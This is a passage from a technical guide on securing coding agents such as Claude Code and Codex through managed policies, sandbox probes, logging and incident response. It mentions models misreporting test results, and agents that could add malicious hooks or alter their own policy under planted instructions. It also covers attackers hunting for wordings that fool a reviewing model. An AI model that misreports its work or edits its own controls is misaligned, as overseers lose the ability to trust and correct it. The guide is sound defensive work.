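When a managed policy contains an error, Claude Code tries to keep as much of the policy as possible. It skips entries it can't use, such as a malformed permission rule, and then drops any top-level setting whose value is still invalid. But a missing comma makes the whole file invalid JSON, so none of the file's settings take effect.

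Dropping the faulty part suits a display preference, but a security control may disappear with it. By the documented rule, an invalid value inside the `sandbox` block could remove the whole block if Claude Code can't repair it. Anthropic has therefore given some keys a stricter fallback:

| Setting | What Claude Code does if the value is invalid |
|---|---|
| `allowedMcpServers` | Admits no tool servers; if only one entry is bad, removes that entry |
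| `availableModels` | Permits only the default model; if only one entry is bad, removes that entry |
| `forceLoginOrgUUID`, which limits logins to one organisation | Lets nobody log in |
| `allowManagedHooksOnly`, `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, `enforceAvailableModels`, `disableCommandPluginSources` | Treats the restriction as on |
| `crossSessionInbound`, which governs messages from other sessions | Refuses the messages |
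| `sandbox.credentials` | Changes a repairable entry to `deny` and removes the others |
| `deniedMcpServers` | Removes a bad entry, but drops a wholly invalid list |
| `requiredMinimumVersion`, `requiredMaximumVersion` | Drops the value |

Anthropic gives reasons for the last two rows. Treating an unreadable list of forbidden tool servers as a ban on all tool servers would block servers that the policy never named. The version limits fail open so that a bad policy update can't stop Claude Code from starting on every machine. That is a reasonable tradeoff for most customers, but the hypothetical firm relies on version 2.1.285 or later to stop repository settings from loosening the sandbox. If the firm mistyped the version number, older copies would start normally and still let repository settings loosen the sandbox.

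In an interactive session, the developer sees a dialog listing the invalid entries, but a scripted run prints them to its error output, where they may go unread. The firm should therefore configure the system that starts each repair to stop if the output contains a validation error.

Claude Code is stricter when a helper program computes the policy. It won't start if the helper's output still breaks the format after those small repairs. This makes failures clearer, but one bug in the helper can stop every developer at a firm from using Claude Code.

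### Sessions that never receive the policy

Claude Code has to download a cloud policy. If a developer signs in while the program is starting, it waits up to five seconds for the policy. Otherwise it opens the session while the download continues, so a machine without a cached copy runs for a short time without the cloud policy. If the download fails, the session continues without the cloud policy, but any policy on the device still applies.

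This matters for the build-repair agent because the firm deletes each virtual machine after one repair, so every repair is a first launch with no cached copy of the policy. The firm should put the managed settings file in the virtual machine's image and, if it also uses the cloud console, set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` in that file. Claude Code then exits if it can't download the current policy. On laptops, this setting would make Claude Code unavailable during an outage at Anthropic, but the repair agent needs Anthropic's service for its model anyway.

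In June, Codex's documentation described cloud delivery of requirements as "best-effort", meaning that Codex continued without them if it had no valid cached copy and the download failed. Codex's developers had changed the command-line version in February to stop in that case, so the documentation may have been out of date. A firm can check whether its own version stops by starting it on a fresh machine with the policy service blocked.

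Some sessions don't use a given source at all:

| Session | Reads Anthropic's cloud console | Reads the device policy or file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal, editor or the desktop app's Code tab | Yes | Yes, by default only if the cloud supplies no policy |
| Session in Anthropic's cloud | Yes | No |
| Cowork on the user's machine | No | Yes |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine, or run remotely | No | No |
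| Claude Code through another model provider, such as Amazon Bedrock | No | Yes |
| Claude Code with another organisation's login | No | Yes |
| Another vendor's agent | No | No |

An administrator who requires a full virtual machine for Cowork gets stronger isolation, but the device's Claude Code policy does not apply inside the virtual machine. The administrator therefore needs to decide whether the virtual machine's own limits are enough without that policy.

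The situation in the row about other providers usually results from an ordinary business choice. For example, a team may buy its model access through Amazon without realising that the cloud policy no longer applies to it. A firm can cover that team with a device policy, or with a self-hosted gateway that delivers managed settings to the team's clients.

GitHub's Copilot had similar gaps. Its central settings covered only the command-line tool and the VS Code editor until GitHub (2026) announced on July 27 that they also covered the Copilot app and the cloud agent. The setting that stops developers from bypassing approval prompts still applies only to the interactive clients. Nobody is there to answer prompts during a cloud task, so a firm that relies on them needs another control for cloud tasks.

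A developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit the managed file, and so can an agent running with the same rights. Device-management software can restore the file on a schedule, but if it runs once a day, the wrong policy may apply for most of a day. Anthropic describes its cloud-delivered settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because on an unmanaged device even a user without administrator rights can bypass them. It recommends device policies for stronger enforcement.

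Even machines that receive the policy can get updates late. Claude Code checks for cloud policy changes every hour and device policy changes every 30 minutes. Some cloud changes, including new hooks, also don't take effect until the developer accepts a dialog. A firm that tightens its policy after an incident should ask everyone to restart their agents, because sessions that have been open for weeks may not have picked up the change.

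### Stored policies that nothing enforces

Some systems accept, store and display a policy but depend on a separate component to enforce it. Kubernetes network policies are a common example. An administrator submits a rule that blocks outgoing traffic, and Kubernetes saves it. The network plugin, the software that connects the containers, then has to read the rule and block the traffic. minikube's *Network Policy* warns that the rule has no effect if the plugin doesn't support it. The standard installation of minikube, a small version of Kubernetes that developers run on their own machines, doesn't support these rules.

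Kubernetes (2021) names Flannel as a network plugin that doesn't support network policies and notes that others implement only part of the standard. For instance, some can't match a port by name. If the firm moves the build-repair agent to Kubernetes, it has to confirm that the plugin supports every feature its rules use. Tenable's *5.3.1 Ensure that the CNI in use supports Network Policies* tells auditors to check that the plugin handles both incoming and outgoing traffic. A policy meant to keep an agent off the internet depends on the plugin's control of outgoing traffic.

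GitLab's agents have a similar dependency. An administrator can list allowed and blocked domains on a settings page, but GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* says that these lists apply only if a sandbox program works inside the job's container. If the program is missing, the job still runs and can contact any address its host can reach. The job prints a warning in its log, but the lists on the settings page look the same.

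GitLab offers a setting that makes such jobs fail instead. It checks whether the sandbox command exists in the job, so it can't guarantee isolation in a project that supplies its own container image. An administrator who needs a guarantee should also restrict traffic where the jobs run, with a firewall on the host or a working Kubernetes policy.

Log-only modes deliberately leave enforcement off. AgentCore Policy, an Amazon service that checks agents' tool calls at a gateway, can evaluate a rule on real traffic and record what it would have done. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends testing a new rule this way for days or weeks before enforcing it. The `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` metric counts the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed. If it stays at zero, the firm can enforce the rule without blocking current traffic. A zero doesn't mean the rule would stop an attack,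 since there may not have been one during the test.

The service has two log-only settings, one for each rule and one for the whole policy engine:

| Engine setting | Rule set to `ACTIVE` | Rule set to `LOG_ONLY` |
|---|---|---|
| `ENFORCE` | Enforced | Only logged |
| `LOG_ONLY` | **Only logged** | Only logged |

An administrator can switch on every rule and still block nothing, because the engine has its own setting in the gateway's configuration. The list of rules is also easy to misread. In AWS's example, a log-only rule has an `enforcementMode` of `LOG_ONLY` but a `status` of `ACTIVE`, so someone who checks only the status could think the rule is blocking.

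Both settings default to enforcement, so the main danger is tests that nobody finishes. The firm should set an end date for each test and name someone to decide whether to enforce the rule or delete it.

### Keeping the agent away from its own policy

The build-repair agent can edit almost any file in the web shop's repository, and some of those files may configure agents. They can contain permission rules, hooks and commands that start tool servers. Planted instructions could lead the agent to add a malicious hook, which NVIDIA warns can affect every user who clones the repository.

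NVIDIA therefore wants products to block every change an agent makes to its configuration, even if a person approves the change at a prompt. Only a person editing the configuration file directly should be able to change it. This rule makes writing hooks less convenient for developers, because agents are good at small programming jobs like this. Developers can still ask the agent to draft a hook in an ordinary text file and then copy it over themselves, which takes a minute and gives them a reason to read it.

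One way the firm can protect its policy is to make the configuration directories in the virtual machine read-only, including those inside the repository. The operating system or the mount has to enforce this, because permission rules don't apply to scripts.

An administrator account owns the managed policy file, and the agent runs as an ordinary user who can read the file but not change it. In June, Codex on Windows kept its managed defaults in the user's home directory, although its enforced requirements were in a system directory. The user can also change Claude Code's last-resort registry source. Neither location is suitable for a rule that the agent must not alter.

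Programs named in the policy need the same protection as the policy itself. An administrator can require Codex to run a checking script before each command, but OpenAI notes that Codex doesn't distribute the script, so the firm has to install it separately. If the agent can write to the script's directory, it can change the check without changing the policy.

Finally, a second person reviews policy changes. Copilot's central settings can be stored in a file in a company repository. Once someone commits a change to the default branch, supported clients pick it up within about an hour. The repository keeps a history of every change, but anyone who can push to that branch can change the policy for the whole company. The branch therefore needs a rule requiring the security team's approval, and the agent's credential shouldn't give access to the repository. In the web shop's repository, a similar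 rule should require the platform team's approval for any change to the agents' configuration directories, since a developer reviewing a build fix may not know what a new hook does.

Products can also let a repository's settings tighten the policy but not loosen it, which limits the damage those settings can do. In GitLab's strict mode, a project can block more domains, but the platform ignores any that the project allows. Codex ignores a repository's configuration unless the user trusts the project. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, even a trusted project can't redirect credentials or change the login for the model provider.

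### Temporary exceptions and drift

Machines that start with the same policy gradually diverge, which administrators call configuration drift. Much of it begins with a sensible exception, such as when a developer needs one more domain to finish a release, or when a new rule blocks legitimate work and an administrator moves it back to log-only mode for the afternoon. Once the work succeeds, nobody has an urgent reason to restore the old setting. A firm that grants two such exceptions a month and removes none will have 24 after a year, compared with about two at a time if each expires after 30 days.

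NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to single approvals and says products should never save them. A developer may have a good reason to let the agent edit a shell start-up file once, but a saved approval would also cover a malicious edit the following week. Asking every time means more prompts, and the testers in Anthropic's study grew worse at catching dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. It therefore works best for rare actions.

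An exception can also remove more than its author intended. In the June version of Codex's cloud requirements, a user who belonged to several groups got only the first matching group's rules, even if later groups set requirements that the first one omitted. Suppose the firm creates a group called "exceptions", places it first, and gives it one line permitting a different approval policy. Anyone who joins loses their usual group's sandbox requirement, unless the device policy or a local file supplies it. To avoid this, the exception group needs a full copy of the ordinary requirements with the one line changed.

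Codex also lets administrators vary the sandbox requirement by host name, for example to allow more on build servers than on laptops. OpenAI cautions that a host name doesn't prove which device is connecting. The feature is convenient for sorting machines, but it protects them poorly because a laptop with a matching name would get the looser rule.

On machines that get their policy from files, administrators can grant exceptions through Claude Code's managed directory. They can split the policy into several files, which Claude Code reads in alphabetical order. The firm could put an extra domain in its own file, with the expiry date in the file name, and have the device-management system delete it that day. Deleting the file restores the original policy without anyone editing it. Claude Code combines lists from all the files, so an extra file can add a domain but can't lift a deny rule. For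 single values, a later file replaces an earlier one, so a file meant to add one domain could also turn off the sandbox if someone pasted in too much.

Some local configurations will still drift from the managed policy because of manual fixes or because a machine was off during an update. OpenAI advises administrators to compare the two periodically. The firm should treat each difference as either an error to correct or an exception that needs an owner and an end date.

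### When one fault removes two layers

Operators use several layers of control because any one may fail. A second layer helps less if it would fail for the same reason as the first.

Suppose that 2% of the firm's 500 machines lack the sandbox and 2% lack the network restrictions. If the two faults are independent, 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of machines would lack both controls on average. That is 0.2 machines, so the firm would probably have none. But if both controls come from one policy source, and that source fails to load on 2% of machines, those 10 machines lack both.

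| How the two layers fail | Share of machines with neither | Machines out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.04% | 0.2 |
| One-tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause | About 0.23% | About 1.2 |
| Always from the same cause | 2% | 10 |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the middle row, a shared fault affects 0.2% of machines, and separate faults in both layers add about 0.03%. Even this small amount of sharing makes the total nearly six times the independent estimate.

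On the firm's laptops, the sandbox, the domain list and the rules against web tools all come from one managed settings file. A missing comma can remove all three, so they count as one layer here. The unattended repairs are better protected because the network team runs the filter around the virtual machine and the git host enforces the limits on the agent's token. Neither control depends on Claude Code reading its settings.

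A second source can also reduce the number of machines left without a policy. If the cloud console and the device file each fail to load on 2% of machines for unrelated reasons, and each contains the complete policy, only 0.04% get no policy. A mistake in the policy's text would still reach every machine if someone copied it into both sources. The firm should therefore update the device file first, on a few machines, and change the cloud copy only after the new version has worked there for a day or two. Until then, those test machines must not receive the cloud policy, because Claude Code would use the old cloud copy and ignore the new file.

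## Testing the configuration and monitoring it in use

The hypothetical firm has written its policy and delivered it to every machine, but a correct settings file doesn't guarantee a working control. In 2025, for example, Claude Code didn't enforce an empty allowlist. The firm therefore has to test a running machine. Someone first reads the effective configuration, then has the agent attempt harmless actions, some that should fail and some that should succeed.

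### Reading the settings in force

In Claude Code, the `/status` command shows which managed source the session is using. According to Anthropic, the `Setting sources` line should read `Enterprise managed settings (file)` if the firm deployed a file. If it reads `(remote)`, a policy from the cloud console is in effect instead of the file. Since version 2.1.242, a second line, `Skipped sources`, lists the sources that Claude Code ignored. If the managed entry is missing, the policy never reached the machine, is in the wrong directory or isn't valid JSON. These faults would look the same to a developer, but they need different repairs. A second command, `claude doctor`, lists the invalid entries that Claude Code dropped.

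Claude Code also has a `/sandbox` panel that lists missing packages and the resolved sandbox settings. On the firm's machines, the panel shows an error instead of opening, because a higher-ranking settings source has set one of its main values. The same error would appear if the managed settings had switched the sandbox off, so the error isn't evidence that the sandbox is running.

Codex has similar commands. `/status` shows the sandbox mode and the directories in the workspace. `/debug-config` prints the value of each setting and the configuration layer that supplied it (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Diagnostic Toolkit*). An administrator can use it to find a forgotten file that still selects full access.

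Both products accept launch options that change settings for one session. One of OpenAI's examples turns on network access for a single run of Codex. A check in a developer's terminal can therefore miss a fault in an automated job, so the tester should start the agent with the exact command the job uses.

### Why the agent has to run the test

Commands typed at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so their results don't show whether the agent's own commands are sandboxed. If a developer types a command that writes to the home directory, it succeeds even when the sandbox is working. If a typed connection attempt fails, the office firewall may have blocked it while the agent's commands run without any sandbox.

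Older test instructions may be out of date. Before version 2.1.260, switching off unsandboxed retries put typed commands in the sandbox too, but now it does so only in certain sessions.

Anthropic recommends asking Claude to run each test command. The tester should decline any offer to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. They should also read the command's own output instead of the model's summary, because a model can refuse to run a test or misreport the result.

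A person can test Codex's sandbox directly with `codex sandbox`, which runs any command inside it. OpenAI's *Command line options* still marks `codex sandbox` as experimental. It is convenient for checking a new profile, but in a real session an allow rule might let the tested command run outside the sandbox, so a full test also needs the agent to attempt the action.

### Ten probes for the build-repair agent

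A good test attempts something that only one control would block. If the tester asks the agent to fetch an outside page with `curl`, the rule against `curl`, the sandbox's domain list and the filter around the virtual machine would each block the request, so the test would pass even if two of the three were missing. Fetching a page from the package mirror with `curl` tests only the `curl` rule, because both network controls allow the mirror.

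The firm can run its probes from three places. A small script, stored in a read-only directory of the virtual machine's image, tests the sandbox when the agent runs it. The agent's built-in tools need their own probes because they work outside the sandbox. A start-up program, which runs under the agent's user account before Claude Code opens, tests the outer filter. It can't test the sandbox because it runs outside it.

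| Probe | Run by | Expected result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file in the repository, then one in the home directory | Script | Works, then refused | Sandbox off, file isolation off, or a write path that is too broad |
| Open a dummy `.env` file in the repository | Read tool | Refused | Permission rules not loaded, or a wrong path in the rule |
| Open the same dummy file | Script | Refused | Sandbox off, so the rule doesn't apply to scripts |
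| Fetch a page from the mirror, then from the firm's own outside test site | Script | Works, then refused | Domain list missing, too broad, or overridden |
| Fetch a page from the mirror | WebFetch | Refused | No deny rule for the web tools, and another rule that allows them |
| Fetch a page from the outside test site | Start-up program | Refused | Outer filter missing, or only logging |
| Connect to the production database's port, without logging in | Start-up program | Refused | Outer filter leaves internal addresses open |
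| List the branches of `web-shop`, then of a second, empty repository | Script | Works, then refused by the git host | Token too broad, or a developer's login in its place |
| Create a file in the repository's `.claude/hooks` directory | Script | Refused | File isolation off |
| Open the managed settings file for writing, without changing it | Start-up program | Refused | Agent's account has administrator rights |

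Testing the actions that should work is as important as testing those that should be blocked. Without the first half of the git probe, which should succeed, a tester could mistake an expired token for one with narrow permissions. Similarly, if the mirror is also unreachable, a failed connection to the outside test site may only mean that the machine has no network access.

The tester also has to check why an action failed. Claude Code's proxy returns a 403 error when a request is for an unlisted host. A database client that ignores the proxy fails with a message such as "Network is unreachable". Testing the domain list with such a client would produce the expected failure even if the list allowed the host.

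Each tool server needs its own test. If a server can open files, the agent should try to open the dummy `.env` file through it.

Credential masking is also worth testing. With masking, a sandboxed command on Linux gets a placeholder instead of the secret, and the proxy inserts the real value into requests to permitted hosts. The operator can supply a pattern that picks out the secret within a larger file. By default, if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code skips the entry and the command can read the real file. Masking could therefore stop working if a tool changes the format of its login file. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to print the file and checking that the placeholder appears. It's safer to put a fake secret in the file first, because a failed test would print the real one.

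### When to repeat the test

The firm should run the whole set whenever a repair machine starts. Ten probes take a few seconds if each connection attempt has a short time limit, and the machine can be set not to begin work after a wrong result. *Permission Denied* likewise discards any sandbox that fails its start-up check. Under SI-6, a control in the security catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency, an organisation verifies its security functions at chosen moments, such as start-up, alerts staff to failures and can shut the system down. NIST wrote the catalogue for computer systems in general, but in August 2025 it proposed versions for AI, with separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents.

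On laptops, ten probes at every launch would annoy people, so a weekly run is more realistic. Some events call for an extra run:

- **A product update.** Until version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed host name resolved to. It now refuses names that resolve only to certain local addresses, so the same settings give a different result.
- **A policy change.** The team should write the new probe first and run it under the old policy. If the probe already passes, it can't show that the change worked.
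- **A new tool, tool server or plugin.** Each may work outside the boundary that the existing probes test.
- **A new model.** The sandbox stays the same, but the agent may try different things. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, recommends a full evaluation before an organisation puts a new model version into service.

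One failed probe of a fixed control, such as a file permission or a firewall rule, is decisive because the control handles the same request the same way as long as its configuration stays the same. A pass is narrower evidence because it covers only one request at one moment. For example, a session that opened before its cloud policy arrived could fail a probe that it would pass ten seconds later. Formal analysis can cover every request for some policies, but only probes show whether the running system applies those policies.

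### Controls that rely on a model's judgement

A reviewing model may block an action nine times and approve it the tenth, so one successful block is weak evidence that it will block the action every time. The firm needs a way to decide how many trials are enough.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a forbidden action with probability p, independently each time. The chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

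(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials without an error | Error rate that the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A reviewer with 300 clean trials could still approve about one forbidden action in 100. At that rate, if a firm's agents proposed 20 forbidden actions a week, the reviewer would approve one about every five weeks. Lowering the upper bound on the error rate to a tenth of that would take ten times as many clean trials.

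A small test can expose a bad reviewer. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's reviewer approved 17% of the real cases of overreach. A reviewer with that error rate would catch the overreach in all 20 of 20 trials only about 2% of the time, so an afternoon of testing would probably reveal the problem.

The trials have to resemble the firm's real work and differ from one another. Running one request 300 times measures only how consistently the reviewer treats that request. The test also needs permitted actions, because a reviewer that blocks everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden ones. If the vendor replaces the reviewing model, earlier trials no longer count.

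The rule estimates the average error over the kind of cases in the test, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses inputs to find the worst case. If a reviewer always fails on one particular wording and never on 9,999 others, a random test of 300 wordings has about a 97% chance of missing that wording, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. An attacker who hasn't found such a wording can still keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed about 63% of the time.

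The same caution applies to commissioned attacks. No successes in 720 attempts puts an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate, but only for attacks like the ones the testers wrote. Dehghantanha points out that an attacker may never use the agent, and may instead publish a page or document for it to read. Clean trials can justify letting a reviewer handle routine decisions, but wherever a stranger can choose what the agent reads, the firm should make sure a fixed control also stands between the agent and anything valuable.

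### What to log, and where

Logs record what happens between tests of the configuration. Ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed. OpenAI says its defenders often can't tell from these logs why Codex did something, so it also collects the agent's own records of requests, approvals and results. When an alert arrives, an AI triage agent reads these records and gives its analysis to the security team. If a firm copies this arrangement, its triage agent may accept the monitored agent's own account too readily, as a reviewing model did in Anthropic's monitor tests.

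| What to record | Claude Code event | Codex event |
|---|---|---|
| Settings at the start of a session | `managed_settings_resolved` | `codex.conversation_starts` |
| Whether each tool call was approved | `tool_decision` | `codex.tool_decision` |
| What ran, and whether it worked | `tool_result` | `codex.tool_result` |
| Tool servers in use | `mcp_server_connection` | Tool server events |
| Network refusals | None in current versions; use the outer filter's log | Network proxy events |

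*Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the Codex start event includes the approval policy and the sandbox mode. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the equivalent event in Claude Code lists the managed policy sources found on the machine. An extra setting adds a digest, a short code computed from the whole managed policy. Machines with the same digest run the same policy, so a firm can find the one machine in 500 that differs without opening any settings files.

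Product changes can also break monitoring. For a few versions, Claude Code sent a `safety_event` that could count the connections its sandbox had refused. Anthropic discontinued it, and versions from 2.1.312 onwards never send it. An alert based on that event would no longer fire, which would make it look as if the sandbox had refused no connections.

Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, names five types of event that Claude Code and Cowork export: model requests, request errors, user prompts, tool decisions and tool results. The list omits the settings event and the event for a change of permission mode, which both matter for monitoring the configuration.

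Claude Code exports nothing until the operator turns the feature on. The firm could set these variables in the `env` block of its managed settings:

| Variable | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY` | `1` | Turns the export on |
| `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` | `otlp` | Sends events to a log server |
| `OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_LOGS_ENDPOINT` | The log server's address | Says where the events go |
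| `OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_LOGS_PROTOCOL` | `http/protobuf` | Sets the transfer format |
| `OTEL_LOG_MANAGED_SETTINGS` | `1` | Adds the digest of the managed policy |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | `1` | Adds the text of commands |

The managed settings should always include `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER`, because otherwise a developer or even a repository can set it to `none` and stop the logs. If the logs omit the text of commands, an investigator would know that the agent ran something but not what. Recording that text also puts any password in a command into the log, so the log server needs at least as much protection as the repository.

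The build-repair agent's outer filter needs a new entry for the log server. The inner sandbox should keep blocking that address, because Claude Code sends the records and the agent's commands don't need to. If the log server requires a token, the token should allow only adding new records, since the agent may be able to read the settings file that contains it.

Unattended sessions often use an API key, in which case Claude Code's events don't include the user's name. The events don't identify the machine either. The firm can add both through the `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES` variable, but if any value contains a space, Claude Code omits all the added labels without reporting an error.

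Logs must be stored where the agent can't alter them. An attacker who controls the agent may try to erase the evidence, and Dehghantanha also mentions insiders who disable logging to make a later attack easier. NIST's catalogue includes an option to keep audit records on a physically separate system. The firm has another reason to keep its logs on a separate system, because it deletes each virtual machine after the repair.

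By default, Claude Code deletes session transcripts from the local machine after 30 days, which is too soon for many investigations. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic only found it in August. *Best Practices for Event Logging and Threat Detection* (2024), by Australia's cyber security centre with CISA and other agencies, warns that organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. Keeping full command text for that long is expensive and creates a privacy risk. A reasonable compromise is to keep settings events, approval decisions and network records for 18 months and the full command text for six months.

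### Signs of a misconfiguration

Anthropic's *Monitoring* leaves the detection of unusual patterns to the customer's own log system. These are useful patterns to look for:

| Sign | Where it appears | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No managed source, or only the user-editable part of the Windows registry | `managed_settings_resolved` | Policy didn't reach the machine |
| A digest that differs from the rest of the group | `managed_settings_resolved` | Drift, or an exception that nobody removed |
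| A switch to `bypassPermissions` | `permission_mode_changed` | Bypass mode still available to developers |
| Commands marked `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` | `tool_decision`, with details on | Unsandboxed retries still enabled |
| An unfamiliar tool server | `mcp_server_connection` | No managed list of tool servers |
| Traffic to an unexpected host | Outer filter or DNS log | Filter off, a broad allowlist entry, or a tool outside the boundary |
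| The agent's token in use from an unfamiliar address | Git host's log | Leaked credential |
| An active machine that sends no events | Device list compared with the log server | Logging switched off or broken |
| No refusals at all | Filter and approval logs | Control missing, or only logging |

The last row needs a baseline. If the outer filter normally refuses about three connections a day, at random times, a day without refusals has roughly a 5% chance and deserves no attention. Three such days in a row have a chance of about one in 8,000, so something has probably changed. The change may be harmless, for example if a developer removed a library that kept trying to contact its maker's website.

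The start-up probes make this check more exact. Every repair begins with two connection attempts that the outer filter should refuse, one to the outside test site and one to the production database. If 40 repairs start in a day, the filter's log should contain at least 80 refusals. A lower number means the filter, the probes or the logging has failed, and the firm learns this without waiting for an attack.

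A large number of refusals can also indicate a fault, usually an allowlist that lacks something the agent needs. OpenAI uses its logs partly to look for such faults, by tracking how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts.

For Claude Code's auto mode, the firm should count real refusals separately from reviewer failures. Since version 2.1.301, the `tool_decision` event has distinguished blocked actions from those Claude Code refused because the reviewer was unavailable or returned no usable verdict. However, a check that fails partway can still appear as a block.

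### Responding when a boundary fails

Suppose the outer filter's log shows that a repair machine has sent data to an unknown site. The firm should act in this order:

1. **Stop the agent.** The platform team suspends the virtual machine from outside. Asking the agent to stop isn't enough, because it may be following someone else's instructions.
2. **Cut its network.** The network team blocks all traffic to and from the machine at the outer filter, in case something resumes it or the suspension failed.
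3. **Revoke its credentials.** The git host's administrators cancel the agent's token even if it will expire within the hour. They also look for keys that the agent created, and replace every secret that it could have read.
4. **Preserve the logs.** The security team copies the records and keeps the suspended machine.
5. **Search earlier runs.** Investigators look for the same fault, and for the same behaviour, in other sessions.
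6. **Notify those affected.** The firm tells the owners of any system or data that the agent reached.

The first three steps should take minutes, so the people on duty need authority to carry them out without a meeting. Stopping an agent by mistake delays one repair, but waiting for certainty could mean losing a database. Dehghantanha proposes measuring the time to contain an incident. The firm can measure this in a drill by setting off a test alert and timing how long the token keeps working.

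Evidence is easy to destroy at this stage, so the firm needs a way to postpone the virtual machine's usual deletion. Suspending the machine also preserves its memory, which may contain the last few seconds of unsent activity, because Claude Code sends its events in batches every five seconds by default.

An agent's actions can continue to have effects after the agent is stopped. A branch it pushed may already be running in the build pipeline, and a package it published may be on other people's machines. Investigators should list every system that the agent's credential could change and check each one, starting with those that run code automatically.

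Before searching past runs, the team establishes when the fault began. The policy's change history gives the date of the change, and the settings events show when each machine loaded the faulty version. If the filter was open for 12 days at 40 repairs a day, there are about 480 runs to examine. Someone should compare the number of runs searched with the number of machines started, because Anthropic's first search missed a whole set of transcripts. The team should search the runs even if it discovered the fault through a failed probe and knows of no harm.

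The firm may have to notify people before it finishes the search. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the product did something that its documentation rules out, the vendor also needs to know, because other customers' products have the same flaw. In the United States, CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents.

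NIST's incident response guide, revised in April 2025, treats the lessons from an incident as part of an organisation's ordinary risk management. For the build-repair agent, this means adding a probe for the configuration fault before anyone restarts the agent. The probe should fail on a copy of the old configuration and pass on the repaired one.
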